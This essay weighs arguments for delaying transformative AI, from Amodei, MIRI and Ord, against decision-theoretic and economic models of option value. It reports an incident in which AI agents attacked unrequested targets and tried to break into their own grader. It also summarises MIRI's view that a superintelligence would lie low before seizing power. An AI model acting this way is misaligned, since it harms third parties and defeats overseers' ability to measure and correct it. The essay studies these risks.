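# Delaying transformative AI in order to learn first: the value of waiting and its costs

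## The argument for waiting until we know more

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that could change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The leading AI companies openly aim to build systems that can do anything a human mind can do, which would qualify. Writers often use the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system that matches people across most intellectual work, and "superintelligence" for one that far surpasses them. Some people who expect transformative AI argue that humanity should delay it for a while, because releasing it may be irreversible and with more time we would learn how to do so safely. Few of them want to give it up permanently. Even some who ask for decades of delay hope to see it built, and they disagree with the companies about when to build it and how much we should know first.

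The launch of transformative AI means the point at which its developers have deployed it at scale and nobody can recall it. This definition simplifies what may be a gradual process. Companies release systems in versions and use them internally before customers do, and it may be clear only in hindsight when recall stopped being possible. But the argument for waiting depends on there being such a point, because if developers could reverse every deployment without much difficulty or harm, the sensible course would be to deploy, watch and correct.

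A delay is any deliberate postponement of development or launch, whether it lasts weeks or generations. Launch risk is the probability that launching at a given date ends in irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The definition includes a date because launch risk may be quite different in 2027 and 2037. Someone who argues for delay is claiming that launch risk would fall enough in the meantime to justify the wait.

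People who make the argument seldom lay out its parts, but it needs five premises:

1. Nobody can undo a bad launch.
2. We are uncertain how bad a launch would be.
3. Delay would reduce that uncertainty, or would reduce the danger itself.
4. The people who decide would act on what they had learned.
5. What they learn is worth more than the delay costs.

Each premise can fail. If we could reverse a bad launch, launching would be the easiest way to learn. If we already knew that a launch would go well, we would have no reason to wait. Delay alone teaches us nothing, so proponents must explain how we would learn, whether through research, experiments on existing systems, or the people doing the work becoming more competent. The premise that decision-makers would act on the results gets the least attention and can easily be false. A laboratory that would launch whatever its tests showed gains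 nothing from testing, and a scrupulous laboratory may gain little if its rival would launch anyway. The last premise compares unlike things, because waiting may leave some people worse off and benefit others.

The most common reply to this argument is that people die while we wait, some of them from diseases that transformative AI might have cured. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this point with a comparison to risky surgery. The other main reply is that much of the knowledge comes only from building and using the systems, so we would not gain it by holding them back.

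### Learning whether and learning how

"Learning more about AI safety" can mean finding out whether a particular system is safe, or finding out how to make systems safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the current way of building transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of producing a system that would cause a catastrophe. If research produced a perfect test that identified such systems before launch, launch risk would fall to zero without any improvement in the building method, so long as developers shelved every system that failed. If research instead produced a better method, with a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe, but no test, launch risk would be one in twenty even if developers checked nothing and were unwilling to stop.

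A safety test is useful only to the extent that developers act on its results. A better method for building safe systems depends less on developers' restraint, though they still have to adopt it, and they may not if it is slow or expensive. A developer whose systems keep failing the test also has nothing to launch until it learns how to build better ones. In practice, knowing how to test systems and knowing how to build safe ones are hard to separate, because an engineer who cannot tell whether a system is safe also cannot tell whether a new method has made it safer. Much of the disagreement between advocates of a short delay and advocates of a very long one is about how hard the two are to separate.

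### Amodei's extra year or two

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made the mildest version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026. He called on AI companies to slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities, so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. This was a change of mind, and he gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their performance. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm just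 as misaligned but more capable could seize the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

These reasons for alarm do not justify waiting on their own. The essay's argument for waiting depends on what researchers could learn in the extra time. When an open letter asked for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought the idea made little sense, because its supporters could not say what they would do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents in the world and were not capable of significant deception. He compared studying their alignment (whether a system pursues the aims its makers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He regards current models, by contrast, as an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. If slowing down gave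 developers an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent it on alignment, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

On this view, a year's delay would be very valuable now but would have been nearly wasted in 2023. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what Amodei would use the time for: operational excellence, alignment, interpretability (the science of what happens inside a model) and more testing. Testing helps researchers learn whether a system is safe, alignment research helps them learn how to make it safe, and interpretability could help with both. Operational excellence means doing competently what one already knows how to do, so to that extent Amodei's delay would lower the danger even if nobody discovered anything.

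Amodei's version leans less on irreversibility than the others do. Society could presumably recover from the botnet he describes, at great expense, but the loss of control over AI, which he also lists as a risk, might be permanent. His treatment of uncertainty is also unusual. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) holds that the size of the risk depends on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them, and that the right choices can make it very small. He rejects the comparison of AI development to a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. On this account, waiting helps less by revealing how large the risk is than by letting people proceed more carefully and so reduce it.

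Amodei's case in the November essay also depends heavily on the premise that decision-makers would act on what they learned. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who publishes as thezvi, replied on 2 December in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he could find no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or of why he would notice and stop if that were false. The complaint is fair, because a company's promise to heed bad news gives little assurance if the company has a stake in not recognising it.

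As a remedy, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with roughly the access of an employee. They would verify that a company keeps to its safety practices and help assess its models and training processes. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Such evaluators would make it harder for a company to overlook a warning, though they could not by themselves force it to stop. Mowshowitz says that in practice the labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised.

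Another objection concerns the length of the delay. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He and his colleagues do not think the field is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with the companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement.

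Amodei and Lifland are partly discussing different goals. A year or two could greatly reduce a risk and still leave it large. Cutting a risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent would be a major success for safety research, but 5 per cent would still be far too high for a launch. Amodei mentioned a year or two when he claimed a great reduction in risk. He made the stronger claim, that the risk can become very small, in the later essay, and Lifland's objection applies to that claim.

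### Yudkowsky and Soares: no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods. MIRI's *The Problem* defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if there is no aggressive policy response in the near term. With an estimate that high, MIRI's case for delay barely depends on uncertainty. MIRI wants time to make a safe launch possible, rather than to find out whether a launch would be dangerous.

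The irreversibility premise matters more here than anywhere else in the debate. Engineers get today's models to behave through a long process of failure and correction. MIRI argues that this process will not carry over to superintelligence, because many of the relevant problems do not appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. Good conduct in a system with no real chance of taking power is poor evidence of how a system would act if it had one. Similarly, giving a candidate for office power in a board game, while he knows you are watching, would not show how he would use real power. Any superintelligence would think of the obvious strategy of lying low until an opportunity comes. A theory of how behaviour in training relates to behaviour after deployment might in principle let researchers predict one from the other. But the decisive test of the theory would be to give a superintelligence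 a genuine opportunity to take over, and if the theory were wrong, nobody would be left to revise it. Researchers must therefore solve many of the problems on what MIRI calls the "first critical try".

This conflicts with Amodei's gold mine claim. If the argument is right, a year spent studying current models may teach researchers a great deal about those models and little about the ones that matter. The Hugging Face incident counts to some degree against the strongest reading, since agents well short of superintelligence did show worrying misbehaviour that people could investigate. But MIRI's claim covers many of the problems, not all of them, so it is compatible with learning something from such cases. When a current model misbehaves, that is real evidence of a problem, and researchers can test remedies on it, but its good behaviour afterwards is much weaker evidence that the remedy would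 hold in a system with more to gain from deceiving them. Amodei's year or two could therefore help researchers find faults without showing that no serious ones remain.

If experiments on weak systems will not settle the matter, a delay has to produce knowledge some other way. MIRI expects that a survivable path would need a long delay, which it thinks could easily take multiple generations of researchers. The online supplement to the book, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, proposes making the researchers themselves smarter. It reasons that alignment is solvable in principle, but that people are not yet clever enough for their confidence in a solution to be good evidence that it works. Alchemists, similarly, reliably failed to notice the difference between knowing how to make gold and merely feeling that they knew. Ordinary science can recover from such errors because researchers can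 usually try again.

A few people have done better, such as Einstein, who reached general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. The supplement suggests that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might expect success only when they were going to succeed. The hope is for researchers capable of both kinds of learning, who could find out how to build a safe system and tell, without running the fatal experiment, whether they had succeeded.

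In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the more popular idea of handing alignment research to AI. They argue that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would be clever enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its proposals. They present raising human intelligence as one option among several. Some biotechnology researchers told them of promising near-term approaches, but the two consider it very uncertain whether the plan would work. A large number of enhanced researchers would need years or decades, so the shutdown of frontier AI development has to come first.

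So the supplement invites people who dislike the idea of enhancement to support the shutdown anyway and argue about the rest later. Amodei dismissed the 2023 pause for that same lack of a plan. The two positions are less inconsistent than they look, because they start from different estimates of the danger. Someone who thinks a launch would almost certainly kill everyone has reason to prevent it even if nobody learns anything in the meantime. But that argument against launching supports waiting only if something could eventually end the wait. Yudkowsky and Soares believe something could. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, points out in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they do not think alignment is impossible and would like humanity to build superintelligence in the coming decades. MIRI's minimum condition is a scientific consensus that we can do so without destroying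 ourselves. Their ban is therefore a delay that depends on meeting a condition, whereas Amodei's delay has a rough length.

MIRI does not count on companies or events to ensure that anyone acts on what is learned during a delay. It warns that clear evidence of danger may not produce the political will to stop, and that stopping will cost more as the economy comes to depend on AI. It therefore wants governments to build an "off switch" beforehand by tracking the relevant hardware, confining advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites and settling who can order a shutdown. Members of its technical governance team have drafted a treaty along these lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) would halt dangerous advances in capability while preserving access to the safe applications people already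 have. The delay would therefore deprive people of benefits that future systems might bring, but not of those they already get from current ones.

### Ord's long reflection

A third version of the argument would hold even if engineers solved alignment. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a low level and keep it there, then enter a "long reflection", a period in which people work out what kind of future is worth having before they start building it. His proposal covers every choice that might fix the course of the future, and transformative AI is one of several candidates.

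The uncertainty here is about our own values. A system might do exactly what its makers intended, pass every safety test, and still lock in a world that people would have rejected after more thought. Inspecting the system would not reveal the fault, because the fault would be in its instructions. Ord asks that people be confident enough in their broad aims before they take any irreversible step, but he does not ask that moral philosophy be finished before anyone acts.

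A more modest argument for delay is that it would let legislatures, courts and the public catch up, because they adjust more slowly than AI companies release models. Amodei makes some of this argument when he says that society must have a say in how the technology is used, and that pacing would give society more time to deliberate.

The hardest premise to defend in the argument for a long reflection is that we would learn enough by waiting. Alignment researchers can at least run some experiments, but moral questions have stayed open for millennia, and another century of argument might not bring people closer to agreement. The proposal also presupposes a secure world in which nobody is racing to launch, which is much of what delay is meant to achieve in the other versions of the argument. The case is stronger on irreversibility, because if a launch might permanently settle what the future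 is for, a mistake about values would be as final as a mistake about engineering.

### Slowing, pausing and withholding

Developers can delay AI by slowing development, pausing it, or withholding a finished system. If they slow down, researchers still get new models to study, but later. During a pause, researchers can study only the systems they already have. If a developer withholds a finished system, its own staff can study the system they are worried about, while the public gets neither the benefits nor the direct exposure. Some danger remains, because someone could steal the system or its owners could use it to build the next one.

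Amodei asks for slowing and says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. His November essay, as quoted by Lifland, proposes a legal "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could lengthen this period substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. A hostile blog post, techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, adds that the company delayed its next pretraining run (the long first stage of a model's training) by at least six weeks, and that it had earlier held back its Mythos model from February to June. The post objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the run's original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough for the run to begin.

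How long a measure lasts is a poor guide to how much it delays AI progress. Lifland reports estimates from his group's model of AI progress, which are medians with wide uncertainty. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, if it began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version, kept up throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week postponement of a pretraining run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research would continue in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low. At its proposed length, even the longest of these measures would produce a delay of months, well short of the year or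 two that Amodei wanted for alignment.

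## Why information is worth more before an irreversible act

The value of a delay of months or years depends on what people would learn in that time and what they would then do differently. Decision theorists measure this with the value of information, which is the gain in expected value from learning something before choosing. The expected value of a choice is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

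Suppose, with invented numbers, that a launch has a 0.8 chance of going well and a 0.2 chance of ending in catastrophe. A good launch is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth −200, and never launching is worth 0. Launching now is then worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40,

so someone who had to choose on the spot between launching and giving up should launch. But suppose she can also wait for one period and decide then. Waiting costs 10, whatever she decides afterwards. If waiting reveals the truth, she will launch in the good case and call the launch off in the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 − 10 = 70. If waiting reveals nothing, she will launch anyway, one period late, and waiting is worth 40 − 10 = 30.

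She therefore gains 30 by waiting if she learns the truth, and loses 10 if she learns nothing. The whole benefit of learning comes from the one case in five in which she would otherwise have caused a catastrophe.

### Why free evidence does no harm

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational person never lowers her expected value by looking at free evidence before she chooses. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short version of the proof. List every result the evidence might have and every act she could choose. Let g(k, j) be the value she expects from act j if result k occurs, multiplied by the probability of result k. If she chooses blind, she must take the same act whatever the result would have been, and the best she can do is max_j Σ_k g(k, j). If she sees the result first, she can pick the best act for each result separately, which gives Σ_k max_j g(k, j).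 This can never be the smaller amount, because she is always free to pick the act she would have picked blind:

Σ_k max_j g(k, j) ≥ max_j Σ_k g(k, j).

In the example, launching contributes 80 if the evidence is good and −40 if it is bad, while calling the launch off contributes nothing. Choosing before she sees the evidence gives her 80 − 40 = 40. Choosing afterward gives her 80 + 0 = 80, because she launches only if the evidence is good. The evidence is therefore worth 40 if she loses nothing by waiting for it, and 30 if the delay loses her 10.

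Ramsey sketched an early version of Good's theorem in the 1920s, in a note that stayed unpublished for decades (*Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, Ramsey 1990). Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another early version in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

If the same act is best after every result, the two sides of the inequality are equal and the evidence is worth nothing. With the example's payoffs, launching is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is below one in three. Suppose a research programme will move her estimate from 20 per cent to either 10 or 30 per cent, with equal probability. She would know more afterwards but would launch in both cases, so delaying for that research would be a pure loss.

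Skyrms identifies several conditions that the proof of Good's theorem leaves unstated. One is that the test must not change the thing it tests. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. A capability test that released a dangerous system would have the same flaw. The person deciding must also be certain that she will read the result correctly and then choose the best act. If she would launch regardless of what a perfect test showed, waiting for it would be worth 30, the same as if the test had revealed nothing. If there were an even chance that she would ignore a warning, waiting would be worth 50.

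The theorem also assumes that she has definite probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?*, a paper on decision theory, shows that the result does not carry over to people with imprecise beliefs, and most people's beliefs about transformative AI are probably imprecise. Wheeler reports that, according to Bayesian lore, supposed exceptions to the theorem are cases in which learning has a hidden cost. The theorem shows only that evidence is worth having when it is free. Delaying AI has an obvious cost, so the theorem does not show that the evidence gained would be worth the delay.

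### Good tests and bad ones

Real safety tests make mistakes. Take a test that catches half of the bad cases and raises no false alarms. It will stop a catastrophe one time in ten. The other nine times the system passes and she launches, although one in nine of the systems that pass is still catastrophic. Waiting for this test is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 50.

| What waiting reveals | Value of waiting | Advantage over launching now | Largest delay cost worth paying |
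|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Half of the bad cases | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Nothing | 30 | −10 | 0 |

She should accept a loss of up to 40 from waiting for the perfect test, but only up to 20 for the weak one. If the loss is proportional to the length of the wait, she should be willing to wait only half as long for the weak test.

A test's value can depend heavily on the kind of mistake it makes. An overcautious test might catch every catastrophic system but also fail half of the safe ones. With the example's payoffs, this test is worth nothing, because a third of the systems that fail it are catastrophic, and at that risk launching is worth no more to her than stopping. If a catastrophe is worth −1,000 instead of −200, launching untested is worth −120, so without a test she would not launch. The test that misses half of the catastrophic systems becomes useless, because even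 a system that passes it is too dangerous to launch. The overcautious test is now worth 40, because it clears half of the safe systems and no catastrophic ones. People who fear extinction should therefore want tests that catch every catastrophic system, even if those tests reject many safe ones.

The value of a test also depends on her starting estimate of the chance of catastrophe. On the original payoffs, a perfect test is worth 2 if her estimate is 1 per cent, 40 at 20 per cent, 67 at one in three, and 10 at 90 per cent. The value is greatest when she is undecided between launching and stopping, and falls on either side because the result is less likely to change her mind. If waiting lowers the expected payoff by 10, it is worthwhile only if her estimate lies between 5 and 90 per cent. A confident optimist and a confident pessimist may therefore both see little point in waiting for a test,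 though one would launch today and the other would forbid it. A worse catastrophe gives the optimist more reason to wait. If the catastrophe's payoff were −2,000, a perfect test would be worth 20 even at an estimate of 1 per cent.

This helps to explain why MIRI, which considers the danger very high, mainly wants time to learn how to build a safe system. Suppose waiting provides no test, but research during the wait cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 − 10 = 75, which is more than the 70 she would get from waiting for a perfect test. The test can only prevent a catastrophe by stopping the launch, while the research turns most of the catastrophes into successes. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that delay can be better than acting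 now only if we expect to decide with better information later, or if we expect the act itself to become more beneficial. The economic theory of waiting deals mainly with better information, so on its own it may understate the case for a delay that researchers use well.

### If a bad launch could be recalled

Now suppose a bad launch could be reversed. Developers would notice the trouble within one period and could recall the system after it had done damage of 20. Launching now would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 76, which beats the 70 she would get by waiting for a perfect test. She would learn whether the system was safe either way, but launching would not delay the benefits. Waiting would be better only if the damage before recall exceeded 50.

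McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, give the example of a government that plans a canal through Everglades National Park. The government can reverse a decision to defer the canal, but it cannot restore the park's ecology after building it. It should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin. Waiting would have no value if an investor were certain to recover the cost of an investment. In practice, reversibility is a matter of degree, as the forum post on option value points out. Much of the dispute about AI concerns how much harm a bad system would do before its makers could withdraw it.

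Irreversibility alone does not justify waiting either. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), Ben Bernanke distinguished between what an investor already knows, what she can learn by waiting, and what she will find out only after committing. Only what she can learn by waiting is a reason to wait. If MIRI is right about the first critical try, the most important evidence will arrive only after the commitment, and a delay would have to be justified by better methods or more capable researchers.

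### From wild land to factories

Economists arrived at the value of waiting by studying conservation. In 1964, Burton Weisbrod argued that people who may never visit a park would pay to keep the chance of visiting it. Later economists developed this idea, called option value, into one that depends on risk aversion, the dislike of uncertainty for its own sake. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) identified a different value that does not depend on risk aversion, and Claude Henry published a similar result that year. W. Michael Hanemann later simplified the theory.

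Fisher and Hanemann (1989) set out the resulting model in *Option Value*. A planner decides how much of a tract of wild land to develop now and how much later. She knows the present benefits of development but is uncertain about the later ones, and development is irreversible. If she must develop either all of the land or none of it, the prospect of learning more can give her a reason to wait but never a reason to develop sooner. Economists call this the irreversibility effect, and it can fail when she can develop part of the land. Quasi-option value is how much more waiting is worth when she will learn than when she will not. In the launch example it is 70 − 30 = 40 for the perfect test and 50 − 30 = 20 for the weak one. These equal the largest losses from delay worth accepting, because the decision-maker would launch without new information.

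Fisher and Hanemann apply the model to a partly hypothetical case involving a wild relative of maize, found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, that might allow breeders to produce a perennial crop. They put the expected future benefits of developing its habitat at $3.1 billion and those of preserving it at about $0.8 billion, but still find an option value of $328 million. Developing the land now would make sense only if the immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

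The example assumes that what the planner learns does not depend on whether she develops the land, which Fisher and Hanemann call a very important assumption. It is reasonable for a wild plant, whose properties researchers can study while the habitat stays intact. It is much less obvious for AI, where many people think the useful knowledge comes from building and using new systems.

There is little evidence on how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered less than estimating the forest's ordinary values correctly. By contrast, quasi-option value was large in a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. On average, the compensation people would require for committing now, instead of waiting a year to learn more, exceeded 75 per cent of what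 they were willing to pay for better water. The survey covered only 158 people, and neither study involved anything like a catastrophe, so they offer little guidance on AI beyond showing that the size of quasi-option value depends on the case.

Economists who study business investment developed the same idea through finance. A financial option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that could build a factory has a similar right, which economists call a real option, and it gives up that right when it builds. McDonald and Siegel circulated their model in 1982 and published it in 1986. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* brought the approach to a wide audience.

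In McDonald and Siegel's model the value of a project, V, drifts and fluctuates at random, and the firm can pay a fixed cost F to build it at any time. The firm should build only when V reaches

V* = F × ε / (ε − 1),

where ε is the positive solution of ½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε = ρ. Here σ² is the yearly variance of the project's value, α is its expected growth rate and ρ is the discount rate. If the variance and the discount rate are both 0.02 and the firm expects no growth, ε equals 2 and the firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. An opportunity that would only break even today is then worth 25 cents for every dollar of cost. If the project's value instead tends to fall by 5 per cent a year, waiting is more expensive. The opportunity is worth 6.3 cents per dollar, and by the same formula the firm should build once benefits are about 1.2 times the cost.

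Nobody can measure these quantities for transformative AI, so the doubling is no guide to how good a launch's prospects should be. The model also leaves out rivals who could take the firm's opportunity first. But two of its conclusions still apply to AI. A positive expected value is not enough to justify an irreversible act, and the required margin shrinks as more is lost by waiting.

The argument can also count against imposing a delay by law. *Regulatory real options*, from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, applies the conditions in Dixit and Pindyck's book to regulation. In the book, an investor's option to wait is valuable if the investment is at least partly irreversible, its rewards are uncertain, and she can postpone it. Governments seldom repeal regulations, so a regulator who is unsure of a rule's effects may have reason to learn more before adopting it. A pause on AI that people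 expected to become permanent would need the same scrutiny as a launch.

### Two quantities called option value

Writers on AI and other risks often argue for delay because it "preserves option value", without saying how they would calculate that value. Economists have at least two ways to calculate it, the quasi-option value and Dixit and Pindyck's option value. Fisher (1997) set out to relate the two in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, and in the version published in 2000 he claimed that they were equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in his proof.

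Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains the difference with a two-period model. Dixit and Pindyck's option value compares the best someone can do if she may act now or later, having learned in between, with the best she can do if she must act now or never. In the launch example that is 70 − 40 = 30. The quasi-option value of 40 takes it for granted that she waits, and measures only what the learning adds. The difference between them is the cost of waiting:

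30 = 40 − 10.

Mensink and Requate call the second part, here −10, the pure postponement value. It is what she would gain or lose by launching later if she learned nothing in the meantime.

Confusing quasi-option value with Dixit and Pindyck's value can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose that waiting costs 50 instead of 10. Waiting is then worth 80 − 50 = 30 with a perfect test and 40 − 50 = −10 without any information, so the quasi-option value is still 40. But she would do better to launch now and get 40 than to wait and get 30. Dixit and Pindyck's value is zero because she would not use the option to wait. By Traeger's rules, she should wait if the Dixit–Pindyck value is positive, but she has to compare the quasi-option value with the cost of waiting before deciding.

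Papers use these names inconsistently. The OECD chapter uses "quasi-option value" to mean the value of waiting minus the value of the better of the two immediate choices, which would be 30 here. When an argument for delaying AI appeals to option value, it is worth checking whether the author has already subtracted the losses from delay.

### Why only bad news gives a reason to wait

Bernanke's 1980 paper gives a rule for when to stop waiting. An investor should commit only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that new information will reveal the commitment as a mistake times the expected size of that mistake. In the launch example, the cost of delay is 10. A perfect test would reveal a mistake of 200 with probability 0.2, and 0.2 × 200 = 40 is more than 10, so she should wait. The weak test would reveal a mistake with probability 0.1, which gives 20, so she should still wait.

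The value of a successful launch does not appear in the rule. If the test result is good, she has only lost time before launching, and if it is bad, the delay has saved her from a catastrophe. Bernanke called this the bad news principle when he published a version of the work in 1983. If a good launch is worth 1,000 instead of 100, launching now is worth 760 and waiting for a perfect test is worth 790, so she still gains 30 by waiting. If the catastrophe is twice as bad instead, her gain from waiting rises from 30 to 70.

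Bernanke points out that, under this principle, it can be right to start a project of small positive value at once but defer one of enormous value. A project certain to yield 5 should go ahead, because nothing learned later could make it a mistake, while the launch worth 760 should wait. So even if AI will probably bring great benefits, waiting may still be right.

Good news still matters to someone who would not launch today. If she puts the chance of catastrophe at 90 per cent, a perfect test is worth 10 to her only because it has a one in ten chance of clearing the system. Bad news would not change her decision. The principle applies to someone who would otherwise launch today, such as a company that expects its next system to be safe enough.

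Greater benefits can also increase the loss from delay. The calculation with the larger prize kept this loss at 10, but if the benefits of AI were ten times as great, people would presumably lose more by going without them for a period. Suppose waiting loses a tenth of the value of a good launch. With a prize of 1,000, waiting loses 100 and a perfect test still saves only 40, so she should launch now. An advocate of launching can therefore fully accept the bad news principle and still object to waiting, if he can show how much is lost with each year of delay.

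## When the prospect of learning does not favour waiting

In the launch example, a perfect test is worth waiting for only if the delay reduces the payoff by less than 40. If the delay reduces it by 45, waiting is worth 35 and launching now is still worth 40, so the decision-maker should launch, even though the launch is still irreversible and the test is still perfect.

When people can choose how far to commit, the prospect of learning more can favour committing further today, even if they can never undo the commitment. The irreversibility effect therefore does not always hold, and economists have spent decades working out when it does.

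### Epstein's condition

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, asked how someone's first decision should change if she expects better information before her second. In his model she chooses x₁, sees some evidence about an uncertain state of the world, and then chooses x₂. Let ξ stand for her beliefs after seeing the evidence, so that ξ_i is the probability she gives to the state z_i. The best she can expect at that point is

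J(x₁, ξ) = max_x₂ Σ_i ξ_i U(x₁, x₂, z_i),

where U is the value of the outcome and her first choice may restrict her second. The condition concerns the slope ∂J/∂x₁, which is how much she would gain from having chosen slightly more x₁. If this slope is a convex function of ξ, better information raises the best x₁. If it is concave, better information lowers the best x₁. If it is neither, the effect can go either way.

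This is because better evidence spreads her possible beliefs further apart. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent. If she learns nothing, her belief stays there. A perfect test would move it to zero four times in five and to 100 per cent one time in five, so her average belief would still be 20 per cent. Spreading beliefs out raises the average of a convex function of them, which curves upward, and lowers the average of a concave one. In effect, Epstein's condition concerns whether a little more x₁ is worth more, on average, to someone who will be well informed than to someone who will still be unsure.

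In an all-or-nothing choice, the prospect of better information can only favour holding back, because information is useless to someone who has already committed everything. Epstein showed that it also favours holding back in some problems that allow partial commitment. For example, a planner who can pave any share of her farmland for highways, but cannot restore it, should pave less now if she expects to learn more. But she should hold back only for evidence that might determine whether she paves any more land. Evidence that could change only how much more she paves, or how much she regrets what she has already paved, should not affect what she does today.

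In Epstein's savings problem, the prospect of learning can have the opposite effect and make a person save less. She divides her wealth between three periods, and before she makes a risky investment in the second, she will learn something about its return. Better information gives her a reason to save more, because she cannot get back what she spends and would have less to invest once she learns. But it also lets her do more with whatever she saves, so she can spend more now. Which effect is stronger depends on her relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to her as she gets richer. If it is 1, doubling her spending halves the value of another dollar. Epstein found that better information makes her save more if her relative risk aversion is below 1, and less if it is above 1.

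The effect on saving can be small. Suppose she has 100, values the three periods equally, earns no interest in the first, and faces an investment that is equally likely to quadruple her money or shrink it to a quarter. By Epstein's formulas, knowing the result before she invests raises her first-period saving from 71.9 to 73.8 if her relative risk aversion is 0.5, and lowers it from 71.1 to 70.3 if her risk aversion is 2.

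Something similar can happen with AI, and the effect can be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a regulator can license up to three AI services in each of two periods and can never revoke a licence. There is a 0.2 chance that having more than three in use would cause a catastrophe worth −200. A licence is worth 10 if she grants it now and 12 if she grants it later, when the services are better. If she will learn nothing between the two periods, she should stop at three, because granting all six would be worth only 66 − 40 = 26. She should also grant all three later, for a total of 36, since each licence she grants now takes the place of a later one worth 12.

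If she will learn the truth between the periods, she should grant three licences now. She has a 0.8 chance of discovering that there is no limit and granting three more, so her plan is worth 30 + 0.8 × 36 = 58.8. With learning, an early licence rules out a later one only if the limit turns out to be real, so the expected loss from granting it falls from 12 to 2.4. The prospect of learning therefore raises the number she should grant now from zero to three, even though she can't revoke any of them. But this works only because three services are safe whatever she learns. The example supports bolder early steps that people could survive being wrong about, which excludes a launch that might end in extinction.

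### What economists found about climate change

Climate change looks like a good case for the irreversibility effect. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, and scientists are still learning how much harm it will do. Several economists concluded that governments should cut emissions more now if they expect to know more later.

*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) weighed this effect against a competing one. Equipment for controlling pollution is expensive, and its owners cannot get their money back if the damage turns out to be slight. Someone who expects to learn more therefore has a reason to invest less in it today. Faster learning would favour lower initial emissions if all the costs of cutting them were recoverable, but Kolstad found that the effect can go either way when some are not. *Learning and stock effects in environmental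 regulation* (1996) used a numerical model of the climate and the economy and found no significant effect from the build-up of greenhouse gases.

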